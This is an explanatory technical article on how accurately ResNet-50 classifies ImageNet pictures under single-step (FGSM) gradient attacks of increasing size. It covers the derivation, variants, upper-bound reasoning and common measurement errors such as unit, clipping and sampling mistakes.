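# How accurately ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet pictures under single-step gradient attacks of increasing size

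## ImageNet, ResNet-50 and adversarial pictures

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer neural network that sorts photographs into categories, such as "suspension bridge" or "computer mouse". Microsoft researchers introduced it in 2015, and it became one of the most common test networks in computer vision. Researchers usually measure its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, where it picks the right category for roughly three photographs in four. An attacker who knows the network's internal numbers can make it fail on photographs it had classified correctly, by changing their pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

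The single-step attack, or fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes the least computation of any way to find an adversarial change to a picture. It computes one gradient and moves every colour value in the picture up or down by the same small amount, ε, choosing the direction that raises the network's error. An accuracy curve plots the share of pictures the network still classifies correctly against ε.

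### The ImageNet task

The complete ImageNet collection holds more than 14 million pictures, but researchers normally use the name for a smaller set built for an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how this set was built. The organisers took 1,000 categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and chose them so that no category contains another. Many are narrow, including 120 breeds of dog. The organisers collected candidate pictures from image search engines, then paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object.

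The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training pictures, between 732 and 1,300 for each category, and 50,000 validation pictures, 50 for each. The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test pictures hidden, so published accuracy figures nearly always refer to the validation set. The usual figure is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's highest-scoring category matches the label. Guessing at random among the 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. The competition later ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the label is not among the network's five highest-scoring categories. A network's top-1 accuracy on unaltered pictures is called its clean accuracy.

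"Correct" here means agreement with a label from 2012, and those labels contain more errors than their makers thought. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set with trained annotators and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that 33.3% of the pictures need more than one label and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Much of the gap between the two error estimates probably comes from the method. A worker who sees a picture of a snake and a definition of the Saharan horned viper will tend to vote yes, and one picture with that label actually shows a sidewinder, a different species that looks almost identical to a non-expert. The new labels make little difference to ordinary classifiers, raising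 their top-1 accuracy by at most 1.2%, and most researchers still report results on the old ones.

### ResNet-50 and its deeper relatives

By 2015 researchers knew that deeper networks tended to classify better, but only up to a point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that overfitting did not explain why networks got worse past that point. Their plain 34-layer network made more mistakes on ImageNet than their plain 18-layer one (28.54% top-1 error against 27.94%), and it also did worse on the training pictures. The extra layers could in principle have copied their input forward unchanged, which would have done no harm, but training did not find that solution.

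Their remedy was the residual block. A block takes an input x, passes it through a few layers that compute some function F, and then adds the original input back:

y = F(x) + x

The "+ x" is the skip connection. It adds no parameters, and it makes copying the input easy, because training only has to push F towards zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error dropped to 25.03%, below the 27.88% of the 18-layer version.

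Each block in ResNet-50 has three convolutions, layers that slide small filters across the picture. The first uses 1×1 filters to reduce the number of channels (parallel maps of the picture), the second applies 3×3 filters, and the third restores the original number of channels. The 16 blocks contain 48 layers, and an initial 7×7 convolution and a final classifying layer bring the total to 50.

ResNet-50 takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so its input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The first layers shrink the grid to 56 × 56, and four stages of blocks reduce it to 7 × 7 while the number of channels grows to 2,048. The network then averages each channel over the grid and computes 1,000 scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, lists 25,557,032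 parameters for its version of ResNet-50.

ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 use the same block and input size as ResNet-50. They differ from it almost entirely in the third stage, which has most of their additional blocks. The table's block counts and amounts of computation come from He and colleagues. The parameter counts come from *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which examined a slightly revised version of each network. The clean accuracies come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

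| Network | Blocks in the four stages | Multiply-adds per picture | Parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.8 billion | 25.7 million | 75.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 7.6 billion | 44.8 million | 77.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 11.3 billion | 60.6 million | 78.2% |

Tripling the computation raises accuracy by only a little over two percentage points, which largely explains why ResNet-50, the smallest of the three, became the usual choice. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) calls it the most popular of the family for its balance of accuracy and computation. Researchers also kept choosing it out of habit. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which sets a standard test for the speed of machine-learning hardware and software, adopted ResNet-50 because such studies already used residual networks.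 *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection* (2026) still describes it as a widely adopted baseline.

The name "ResNet-50" specifies an architecture but not its weights. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) lists training recipes that take the same unmodified network from 75.3% to 80.4% top-1 accuracy. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights, one at 76.13% and a newer one at 80.858%. Implementations also differ slightly, for instance in which convolution of a block reduces the spatial resolution. Two reports on "ResNet-50" may therefore describe attacks on rather different classifiers.

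### Loss and the input gradient

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. This number is the loss, and for classifiers it is almost always the cross-entropy loss,

L = −ln p_y

where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. At p_y = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. At p_y = 0.1 it is 2.3, and a network that spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 categories would have a loss of 6.9.

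A gradient measures how the loss would change if each of the numbers it depends on changed slightly. During training, those numbers are the network's 25 million parameters, and the training program shifts each one in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the picture's 150,528 colour values, which has one entry per value. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it slightly would. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, also computes this gradient, in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

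*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that when p_y is extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the picture would make the network misclassify it. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

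### Adversarial pictures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r while keeping all pixel values within the valid range. They made AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, label a variety of photographs "ostrich" after it had classified the originals correctly. The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture.

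Random noise of that size does not have this effect. The same researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers also noticed that many pictures made to fool one network fooled others, including networks trained on different data.

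Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation based on addition. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the score, and the total shift is ε × m × n. For a picture with 150,528 values and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 590m. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only about 1.5m. ResNet-50 is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen.

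Croce and Hein call a picture z adversarial for an original x if the network classifies x correctly but gives z a different label, and the distance between x and z is at most ε. Which pictures count as adversarial therefore depends on the distance measure.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most work on ImageNet uses one of two measures of an attack's size. Both are computed from δ, the list of changes to the picture's 150,528 values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

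- The largest-change measure, written ℓ∞, is the biggest single entry of δ, ignoring its sign: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The Euclidean measure, written ℓ2, is the ordinary straight-line length: ‖δ‖2 = √(Σ δᵢ²).

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 measures can rank changes in opposite order. If only one colour value changes, from 0 to 1, both measures equal 1. If every value in the picture changes by 1/255, the ℓ∞ size is only 0.004, while the ℓ2 size is about 1.5. The perturbation size ε is an ℓ∞ limit, so a small ε allows a faint change everywhere but not a large change to any single value. The single-step attack changes each value by as much as the limit allows.

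Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε is given as a fraction of 255. Here is what three common sizes of ε mean for a value of 120, which gives a medium grey when red, green and blue all have it.

| ε | Share of the full scale | Where a value of 120 can go | ℓ2 size if every value moves by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 119 to 121 | 1.5 |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 116 to 124 | 6.1 |
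| 16/255 | 6.3% | 104 to 136 | 24.3 |

The first row shows the smallest change the file format can hold. At 16/255, two neighbouring pixels that began identical can end up 32 levels apart. Neither measure tracks human vision closely. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues did much to establish the ℓ∞ limit as a standard, and in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) they named better notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for further work.

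### Stronger attacks and adversarial training

FGSM is a white-box attack, which means that the attacker can compute the network's gradients. An attacker without that access can try a transfer attack, which uses a different network to compute the change to the picture. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes computed on one network often fool others too.

The multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is also white-box. It takes a small step along the sign of the input gradient, clips any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit, then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. PGD takes more computation than FGSM, in proportion to the number of steps, but it usually finds pictures that cause more errors within the same limit.

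PGD still requires choosing a step size, and a poor choice makes a network look safer than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, including two refined versions of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients, and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

Adversarial training is the main defence. Each picture is attacked again at every training step, and the model is trained to lower the loss on the altered version rather than on the original, as in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested problems. The inner one is to find the δ within the limit that raises the loss most, and the outer one is to find the parameters that keep this worst loss low.

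### The question behind the curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures a network still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given perturbation size, ε. Measuring it at only one ε can be misleading. For example, one group found Transformers, a newer family of image networks, more robust than convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while another group found no advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different perturbation sizes the two groups used, and recommend plotting the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

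The curve starts at clean accuracy, where ε is zero. It can fall below the 0.1% expected from random guessing, because an attack steers the network away from the right answer. A weak attack may miss a damaging change that exists, so robust accuracy under any one attack can be higher than accuracy against the worst change of that size, but never lower. The curve shows only how much of its clean accuracy one particular set of weights keeps under one particular attack when every colour value may move by up to ε, and how quickly accuracy falls as ε grows.

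## How the single-step attack works

An attacker would have to search over 150,528 colour values at once to find the most damaging change within ε, because no formula gives the maximum of a 50-layer network's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this search by replacing the loss with a linear approximation, for which simple algebra gives the worst change.

### Deriving the formula

Write g for the input gradient, with one entry gᵢ for each colour value. For a small change δ to the picture x, the loss is roughly

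L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

This treats every colour value as if it raised or lowered the loss at a constant rate, whatever happens to the others. The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. Because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, the problem splits into 150,528 trivial ones. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The altered picture is therefore

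x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

and each colour value adds ε|gᵢ| to the sum, so the predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|.

The sign function comes from the choice of limit, not from neural networks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the general rule for how the limit determines the best change in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Under an ℓ2 limit, for example, the best change points along the gradient, and the predicted rise in loss is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

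The formula is exact for some simple classifiers but only an approximation for ResNet-50. Logistic regression computes one weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability, so the change that moves the sum furthest also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99%, though with an ε of 0.25, far larger than anyone would use on photographs.

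### Why the signs matter

Suppose that every entry of the gradient has size 0.001 and that ε is 2/255. The predicted rise in the loss is

(2/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 1.18

The loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct label, so a rise of 1.18 in the loss divides p_y by about 3.3. A probability of 0.9 drops to about 0.28, which is low enough for another label to rank higher.

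With random signs most of the contributions cancel, as they do in a plain weighted sum, and the typical change in the loss is

(2/255) × √150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003

which moves the probability from 0.9 to 0.897, or just as easily moves it up. The two changes have the same ℓ∞ size and the same ℓ2 size, yet one has √150,528 ≈ 388 times the effect of the other. That ratio is a maximum, which the attack reaches only when all gradient entries are equally large. If the entries followed a bell curve around zero, it would be about 310, and if a few pixels dominated the gradient, it would be much smaller.

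Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that the attack's total effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to the number of inputs, so that doubling the pixels would double the damage. The growth is slower because training normally starts from smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, so individual gradient entries shrink as pictures get larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of networks at the start of training, but the proof does not cover residual networks, because they have skip connections. They also found the same growth in trained networks when they enlarged the pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten categories, to as much as 256 × 256.

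### The algorithm

A program that attacks one picture carries out these steps:

1. Run the picture through the network (the forward pass).
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the correct label.
3. Run backpropagation down to the picture, with the parameters fixed, to get the gradient (the backward pass).
4. Replace each entry of the gradient by its sign.
5. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the picture.
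6. Clip any colour value below 0 or above 1 back into the valid range.
7. Classify the altered picture and compare the result with the label.

Step 4 discards the size of the gradient, so the image still gets a full-sized change when the prediction is very confident and the gradient is tiny. Step 4 leaves a colour value unchanged only where the computer has rounded the gradient to exactly zero. In step 5, ε must be measured on the 0-to-1 colour scale, not on the rescaled numbers that the network takes as input. Clipping makes the change slightly smaller than ε in very bright or very dark areas. For example, at ε = 8/255, a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

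*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a PyTorch tutorial, gives working code for the attack on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The code does not attack pictures that the network already gets wrong, and counts them as errors at every ε. This is sensible because a step can occasionally change a wrong answer to the right one by accident. But the tutorial unnecessarily repeats the backward pass for each new ε. The gradient is computed at the original picture and does not depend on ε, so it can be reused for every ε. Testing ten values of ε this way takes one backward pass and eleven forward passes per picture, whereas a ten-step PGD attack at each value would take a hundred backward passes.

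Without clipping, all the altered versions of a picture would lie on one straight line. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along such a line and plotted the network's ten scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. But this isn't guaranteed for every picture, and a large step can overshoot the region where the network fails.

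### Variants

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested several one-step attacks on Inception v3, another convolutional network for ImageNet. Some change the label in the loss, and others change how the gradient becomes a step.

The simplest variant of FGSM uses the network's own prediction in place of the true label, so an attacker can work with unlabelled pictures. This also prevents label leaking, in which a network trained on FGSM pictures learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. If the network classifies a picture correctly, the variant and ordinary FGSM produce the same altered picture, because the prediction matches the label.

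**Least likely class.** Because so many ImageNet categories are breeds of dog, an attack that merely raises the loss may do no more than turn one sled dog into another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore proposed moving the picture towards the category with the lowest predicted probability, y_LL, which for a dog might be an aeroplane:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, y_LL))

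The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the target category. This variant doesn't need the true label either. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found it slightly stronger than FGSM against ordinarily trained networks, with error rates of 69% to 73% for ε from 2/255 to 16/255, compared with 63% to 69% for FGSM over a somewhat wider range of ε.

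The ℓ2 variant adds ε · g/‖g‖2, which keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries, so the most influential pixels change most. It is the best linear attack under an ℓ2 limit. Its ε is a Euclidean length, whereas FGSM's ε limits the change to each colour value, so the two accuracy curves cannot share an axis. An FGSM step at ε = 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of 6.1, about 388 times that of an ℓ2 step with the same ε.

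**Random start.** Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, noticed that the loss can bend sharply very close to the original picture, so that a gradient computed exactly there points in a poor direction. Their attack first moves every colour value up or down by α at random, and computes the gradient at the new point x′. It then takes a step of the remaining size:

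x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

The attack can start with a small random step and still need only one gradient. "Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" tests the least-likely-class version of this attack on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with a total perturbation limit ε of 16/256 and a random step α of half that size. Adding the random step raised the error rate of an ordinarily trained Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to 86.3%.

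When α is half of ε, each colour value ends up either ε away from its original value or back where it began, depending on whether the random sign and the gradient sign agree. If the loss were linear, the random step would add almost nothing to it, and the attack would raise the loss only about half as much as the plain one. It did better, so the linear approximation must be rather poor at 16/256, even for an undefended network.

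Adversarial training often uses a different random start. In the version *SORA* (2026) describes, the program adds uniform random noise between −ε and +ε, takes a gradient-sign step of 10/255 for an ε of 8/255, and cuts any total change larger than ε back to that limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, doubt that the randomness itself helps. They calculate that the random start reduces the average size of the change to that of a plain step of about 7/255, without a random start. In their training experiments, a plain step of that size worked about equally well.

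### Where the linear approximation holds

The step's length matters because the approximation leaves out terms, the largest of which, for a smooth function, grows with the square of that length. An FGSM step has an ℓ2 length of ε√150,528, so raising ε from 1/255 to 8/255 lengthens the step from about 1.5 to 12.2. This multiplies the predicted rise in the loss by 8 but the leading error by 64. ResNet-50 is not quite smooth, because its ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, put kinks in the function, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that shorter steps go with smaller errors in such networks too.

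The approximation works well when ε is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the colour range, a little over 1/255. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whatever the training method. This is good evidence for small ε and small pictures, but it does not show whether the approximation holds for ImageNet at 8/255.

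*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and the paper's method finds every piece that a given line passes through. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed many pieces, and did so more densely than random lines. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The result rules out only the strict version, in which the gradient is constant around the picture. FGSM can still work if enough of the important gradient entries keep their sign, and a line can cross many pieces whose slopes are nearly the same.

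Measuring how much the direction changes is therefore more useful. Tramèr and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step changes to the same pictures on an ordinarily trained Inception v3. The average cosine similarity was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If both changes moved every value by the full ε, they would agree on only about 57% of the signs. The single step also raised the loss to only about 19% of the level an iterative attack reached. The direction FGSM uses on ImageNet is therefore harmful, but usually far from the most harmful one.

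The approximation is also more accurate for some networks than for others, which can distort comparisons. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured departures from linearity on 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures and found them about a hundred times smaller in robustly trained networks than in an ordinary one, probably in part because robust networks have smaller gradients. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports that batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network and is part of the usual ResNet-50, makes the loss less linear. On an easier task than ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation kept 38.07% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255, and one without it kept 28.23%. Batch normalisation therefore appears to make the network more robust when tested with FGSM,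 but the paper's main experiments, which use PGD, suggest that it makes networks less robust.

### Why the result is an upper bound

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines true robust accuracy as the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change within the limit. No one can check every change to a photograph, because the permitted changes fill a box with 2^150,528 corners. FGSM tries one corner. A misclassification there proves that the picture is not robust, but a correct classification leaves most of the box untested, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) also points out. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

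The bound gets looser as the loss departs further from linearity. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures this departure with γ, the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere within the limit. The highest loss within the limit is at most L(x) + ε Σ|gᵢ| + γ, and the loss at the FGSM picture is at least L(x) + ε Σ|gᵢ| − γ, so the single step falls short of the worst case by at most 2γ. Finding γ requires a search within the limit, which takes about as much computation as a multi-step attack.

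FGSM can be much weaker than an iterative attack against an undefended ResNet-50. Doldo and colleagues attacked one on ImageNet with PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step. They used ε = 4/255 and steps of 1/255, and the median picture needed only three steps to be misclassified. Three steps change each colour value by at most 3/255, so at least half of the pictures did not need the full allowance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers never to use FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation and notes that it was never meant to be a strong one.

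A researcher who has only single-step results can tighten the bound a little, without computing another gradient, by counting a picture that fails at one size as a failure at every larger size. A change of 2/255 is also permitted at 4/255, so the failure still counts even if the larger step overshoots and the network classifies the picture correctly again.

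## Setting up the measurement

Two correctly implemented attacks on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.02 can give very different accuracies if they use different weights, crop the photographs differently or measure ε on different scales. Attack sizes are easiest to compare in levels, where one level is 1/255 of the colour range.

### Weights, cropping and evaluation mode

PyTorch's *resnet50* reference page lists the original weights as IMAGENET1K_V1 and the newer, more accurate ones as IMAGENET1K_V2. The DEFAULT option currently loads the newer set, but PyTorch warns that this may change across versions, so the same script could attack a different network after a software update. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* describes the training recipe for the newer weights.

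ResNet-v2-50 is a revised architecture that applies batch normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution instead of after it. It is unrelated to the "V2" in the name of PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 weights, so an accuracy curve for ResNet-v2-50 describes a different network.

The choice of weights affects robustness as well as clean accuracy. In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) used a multi-step ℓ2 attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures to measure how large a change halves the accuracy of three versions of ResNet-50. The change, given as a root-mean-square average over all colour values, was 0.10 levels for PyTorch's weights, 0.15 for a set from the software library timm, and 2.56 for an adversarially trained set.

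Each set of weights also has its own recommended way to prepare the photograph. For the original PyTorch weights, the program resizes the picture to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 × 224. For the newer weights, it resizes to 232 pixels and takes a crop of the same size. On a square photograph, the first crop keeps 77% of the area and the second 93%. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes another set of ResNet-50 weights, trained at 224 × 224 but tested at 288 × 288. The larger input gives the attack 248,832 colour values to change instead of 150,528.

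The program should apply the attack after resizing and cropping, to the exact values the network classifies. If it changed the full photograph first, resizing would blend neighbouring pixels and partly cancel the perturbation.

The network must be in evaluation mode. In training mode, batch normalisation uses averages computed from the current batch, so the prediction for one picture can depend on the others in the batch. Each forward pass also updates the network's stored averages, so the network changes during the test. Evaluation mode uses the stored averages without updating them. PyTorch networks start in training mode, so the code must call `model.eval()` before the measurement begins.

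### The commonest unit error

Before classification, the program normalises the picture. It subtracts a mean from each colour value x, on the 0-to-1 scale, and divides by a standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / sd

The standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Adding a step s to z therefore changes x by only s × sd. For s = 0.02 in the green channel, that is 0.02 × 0.224 × 255 ≈ 1.14 levels. The same number means something else on other scales:

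| Scale on which the program adds 0.02 | Change in levels |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5.1 |
| −1 to 1 | 2.55 |
| Normalised with the ImageNet means and standard deviations | 1.14 to 1.17, depending on the colour |

The middle row matches TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM*, a tutorial that attacks MobileNetV2, a smaller network with inputs from −1 to 1.

The mistake is hard to spot because the attack still works and only the label on the horizontal axis is wrong. Dividing by a positive number does not change the sign of the gradient, so every colour value moves in the right direction.

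Sarkar, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attacked three networks, including ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. They describe an ε of 2% as a change of about 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, but 2% of 255 is 5.1. Their description makes sense only if the program added 0.02 after normalisation, as the attack code in UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10* does by default. The tutorial explains the size in nearly the same words. It also supplies 5,000 pictures in batches of 32, which makes 157 batches, and Sarkar and colleagues report 157 iterations, so they probably used this code or something close to it.

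If so, their range of 1% to 10% covers about 0.6 to 5.8 levels, rather than the 2.6 to 25.5 that a literal reading of the percentages gives. ResNeXt-50 had a top-1 error of 87.62% at "2%". The remaining 12% would then be its accuracy against a change of little more than one level, rather than five.

Sarkar and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a much slower method that searches for the smallest harmful change. Its top-1 errors match those of FGSM to the second decimal place for all three networks at all ten attack sizes, which is a second problem with the results. They noticed the similarity but left the explanation to future work. Two such different methods would hardly agree thirty times by chance, so a fault in the program is more likely, and the figures are not evidence about the Carlini-Wagner attack.

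### Clipping and rounding

A safe order, used in Inkawhich's code, is to undo the normalisation, add the perturbation, clip to the range from 0 to 1, and normalise again. Alternatively, normalisation can be the first step inside the network, so that the attack only handles values between 0 and 1. The example script *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py*, for the attack library Foolbox, does this.

Clipping on the wrong scale does more damage than not clipping at all. Normalised red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25, so a program that clips them to the range from 0 to 1 would erase all detail darker than the mean. The UvA tutorial clips only when it displays a picture, so the network sometimes classifies pictures containing colours brighter than white or darker than black. Converting the original and attacked pictures back to the 0-to-255 scale and printing the largest difference between them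 catches most of these faults. At ε = 4/255, the difference should be 4.

Maho and colleagues call it a mistake to ignore rounding, since a real attacker has to supply a picture made of whole levels. If the original picture holds whole levels and the FGSM step ε is below half a level, rounding restores the original exactly. When ε is between 0.5 and 1.5 levels, rounding turns every step into a step of one level. The curve for rounded pictures is therefore flat until ε reaches half a level, and after that it changes only in steps. Other attacks can do more with small changes because they need not change every value equally. For example, a root-mean-square change of 0.10 levels could mean that 1% of the colour values move by one level and the rest stay the same.

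When the attack size is a whole number of pixel levels, such as 4/255, an 8-bit picture needs no rounding after the attack. But some programs resize pictures in decimal numbers, which leaves fractional levels in the crop. These programs should round the crop before attacking it.

### Choosing the values of ε

Attack sizes below one pixel level (1/255) are still worth testing, without rounding, because ordinarily trained networks lose a lot of accuracy there. In Sarkar and colleagues' test, ResNeXt-50 dropped from 89.8% accuracy to 22.1% at the smallest size, about 0.6 levels. A curve starting at 1/255 would have missed most of that drop. The graph should make clear that these points show how the network responds to very small changes, not what someone could do with an ordinary picture file.

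The Foolbox script tests a ResNet-18 with PGD at thirteen attack sizes. Seven of the twelve nonzero sizes are below one level (1/255), and the smallest, 0.0002, is about a twentieth of a level. For ResNet-50, a reasonable grid would be 0, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. The nonzero sizes double at each step, which suits a logarithmic axis, though zero then needs a separate mark. The grid must include zero, as Inkawhich advises, because it gives the clean accuracy, and if that is wrong, the rest of the curve is wrong too.

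### Which pictures count

An attack can only break pictures that the network classified correctly to begin with. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define two measures that treat the other pictures differently:

- Accuracy under attack is the number of attacked pictures classified correctly, divided by all test pictures.
- The attack's success rate is the number of pictures that were correct before the attack and wrong after it, divided by the number that were correct before.

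Suppose a network has 76% clean accuracy and the attack succeeds on 60% of the pictures it classified correctly. Its robust accuracy is 0.76 × 0.40 = 30.4%, whereas subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 40%. Both measures are legitimate, but a curve based only on initially correct pictures starts at 100% and hides differences in clean accuracy. Accuracy calculations also differ, to a smaller extent, in how they treat pictures that the attack accidentally corrects. Dong and colleagues' formula counts them as correct, while Inkawhich's code counts them as errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that some papers' definitions of "adversarial example" require the original to be classified correctly and others don't.

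The program must also compute the gradient on the network it is testing. Dong and colleagues criticise an earlier testing platform, DeepSec, for evaluating defended networks on pictures made by attacking undefended ones. Similarly, using PyTorch's original weights to make the attacked pictures and testing them on the newer weights would be a transfer attack, which is usually weaker.

### Sampling error

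Testing n pictures gives an estimate of the accuracy p on the much larger pool of similar photographs. The usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Pictures tested | Measured accuracy | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 30% | ±0.4 |
| 10,000 | 30% | ±0.9 |
| 1,000 | 30% | ±2.8 |
| 15 | 53.3% | ±25 |

Dong et al. and Maho et al. both used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which is enough to show the shape of an accuracy curve but not to distinguish between two networks that score 30% and 31%.

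Comparisons between two networks are more precise when both are tested on the same pictures, because only the pictures that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If, out of 1,000 pictures, network A alone is right on 40 and network B alone on 20, A leads by two points, with a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. With separate samples of the same size and accuracies near 30%, the margin would be about ±4 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

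The formula assumes a random sample. The UvA tutorial reads its pictures in category order, and the examples it displays from the first batch are all fish, so a run stopped after a few batches would cover only the first few categories. The tutorial's 5,000 pictures also seem unusually easy. An ordinary ResNet-34 classifies 80.9% of them correctly, compared with a published accuracy of 73.3% on the full validation set, and sampling error of about 1.2 points cannot explain the gap. Some of them may be training pictures. By contrast, Maho and colleagues measured 77.9% for PyTorch's ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures. If they used the original weights, which have a published accuracy of 76.13%, the difference is well within the expected sampling error.

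*Exploring Secure Machine Learning Through Payload Injection and FGSM Attacks on ResNet-50* (Yadav, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on only 15 pictures. The network classified eight of them correctly (53.33%) both before and after the attack, but the sample is too small to show that ResNet-50 resists FGSM. The simple formula for the margin of error is unreliable with so few pictures, and an exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 79%. The paper also gives no value for ε, so the result cannot be plotted on a curve of accuracy against attack size.

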